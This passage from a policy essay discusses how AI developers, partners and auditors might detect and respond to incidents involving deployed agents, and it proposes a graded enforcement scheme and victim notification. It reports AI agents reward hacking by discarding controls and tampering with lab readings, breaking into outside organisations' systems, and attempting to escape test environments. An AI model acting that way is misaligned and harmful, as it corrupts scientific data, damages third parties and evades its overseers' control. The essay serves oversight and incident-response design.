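Keeping logs isn't enough. In a letter about the Irregular incidents, which went unnoticed for months, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress complained that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. Monitoring can also fail silently. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months, and according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic hadn't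 noticed earlier. Because the company had kept the conversations, it could search them afterwards, and it found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help. A developer should regularly send test cases through its filters, since an absence of alerts may only mean that the filters are off.

The partner is much better placed than the developer to discover reward hacking, because it knows what the agent is allowed to do and can compare the agent's conclusions with laboratory results. But it also has reasons to keep quiet, since reporting the problem might lead it to lose its access, damage its reputation or get it sued.

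Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards combine the two. The customer can store the data in its own cloud account, while Anthropic runs the automated detection. Flags go to the customer's staff, and Anthropic's employees don't need to review them. This works well for a bank whose employee has lost a password, because the bank wants to know and will act. It works less well for outsiders such as the shop, because if the security firm's agent has broken in, the firm's own staff decide what happens to the warning. Under OpenAI's version, the developer at least learns that there was an alert.

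An independent auditor has less reason than the developer or its partner to hide bad news, and can examine both. METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents is the closest real example, but it began after the damage was done. No auditor could monitor a partner's traffic continuously, either.

Auditors can check for common workflow faults with little effort by sampling. If an auditor reads 300 randomly chosen screens and finds no tampering, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. But a sample of this size is nearly useless for detecting rare misuse. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of containing one.

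The best arrangement therefore depends on the type of failure. For misuse and for agents that leave their target network, the developer should run the detection, using a scope the partner provides. For tampering with scientific data, the partner should monitor and report what it finds, and an auditor should check a sample. Where the developer has relaxed its safeguards, it should also receive enough information about a serious alert to know whether an outsider is in danger, even if the partner would rather not share it.

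### A graded response

Developers have reserved plenty of powers over partners. Anthropic's policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*, lets it slow, suspend or end a customer's access and block or modify outputs. (Quietly modifying the outputs of a safety screen could itself corrupt the data, so the developer should tell the partner if it does this.) Google Cloud may ask the customer for an explanation first, and can suspend or terminate access if the customer doesn't fix the problem or if the abuse is severe or recurring. Neither policy sets out how much evidence each step needs. A reasonable scheme might look like this:

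| Step | Evidence that should trigger it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Query the partner | An alarm that a second review can't explain | An agent removes controls only from plates that failed the quality check |
| Restrict the deployment | A probable fault that the developer can contain without stopping the work | The same agent loses its permission to edit readings |
| Suspend access | Serious harm that is likely to continue, or a partner that won't answer or make repairs | An agent is still inside the online shop's systems |
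| Notify those harmed | Good reason to believe that an agent affected an identifiable outsider | The log contains the shop's address and its customers' names |
| Correct the model for all partners | The same behaviour at unrelated partners or in the developer's own tests | Agents at three drug companies discard controls |

The steps don't have to happen in this order. If an agent is in the middle of a break-in, the developer should suspend it and notify the victim at once, and can ask the partner questions later.

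How much evidence a step needs depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a harmful session causes $1 million of damage if nobody stops it. Pausing one agent's run for a few hours costs the partner $500, and suspending the company costs it $50,000. A raw alarm has a 0.94% chance of being right, so the expected damage is about $9,400, which justifies pausing the run but not suspending the company. After the second review, the chance rises to 30% and the expected damage to about $300,000, which justifies a suspension if no lesser measure would prevent the damage.

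The developer should take small, reversible steps quickly and large ones more slowly. Anthropic already does this in its own high-risk tests, where a classifier that detects an attempt to escape the test environment blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a human. A developer that suspends a partner should explain why, offer a fast appeal and let the partner keep access to its own records, because stopping a laboratory's work halfway through a trial can also hurt people.

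#### Telling the people harmed

A developer needs less certainty to notify outsiders than to suspend a deployment, because a notice imposes little burden and the recipient can check its own logs. At least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them.

Hugging Face did notice the attack. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI publicly identified its models five days later. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. A victim may hold evidence the developer lacks, which is another reason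 to contact it early.

The developer often can't reach an injured person directly. It doesn't know the name of the volunteer in the drug trial, and it shouldn't. But it can tell the drug company that the safety screen may be unreliable and ask for confirmation that the company has informed whoever oversees the trial. If the company doesn't reply and people are still taking the drug, the developer should contact the overseers itself, since confidentiality is a weak reason for silence at that point. These messages are in addition to any report the law requires the developer to make to a regulator.

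#### Correcting the model

Developers already apply what they learn from catching malicious users beyond the individual case. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company disrupted such operations, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where appropriate. Developers should treat an honest partner's accident the same way, because other partners may have the same workflow.

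One case of discarded controls could be the fault of one company's scorer. Three cases at unrelated companies make that explanation less likely, and the developer can test it by running the model on its own screens with the scoring changed. It doesn't have to wait for the result before warning everyone, and an email telling 200 partners to lock their control readings can go out the same afternoon. Retraining may take months, and a new version can disrupt workflows that partners have already tested, so they need notice of the new version too.
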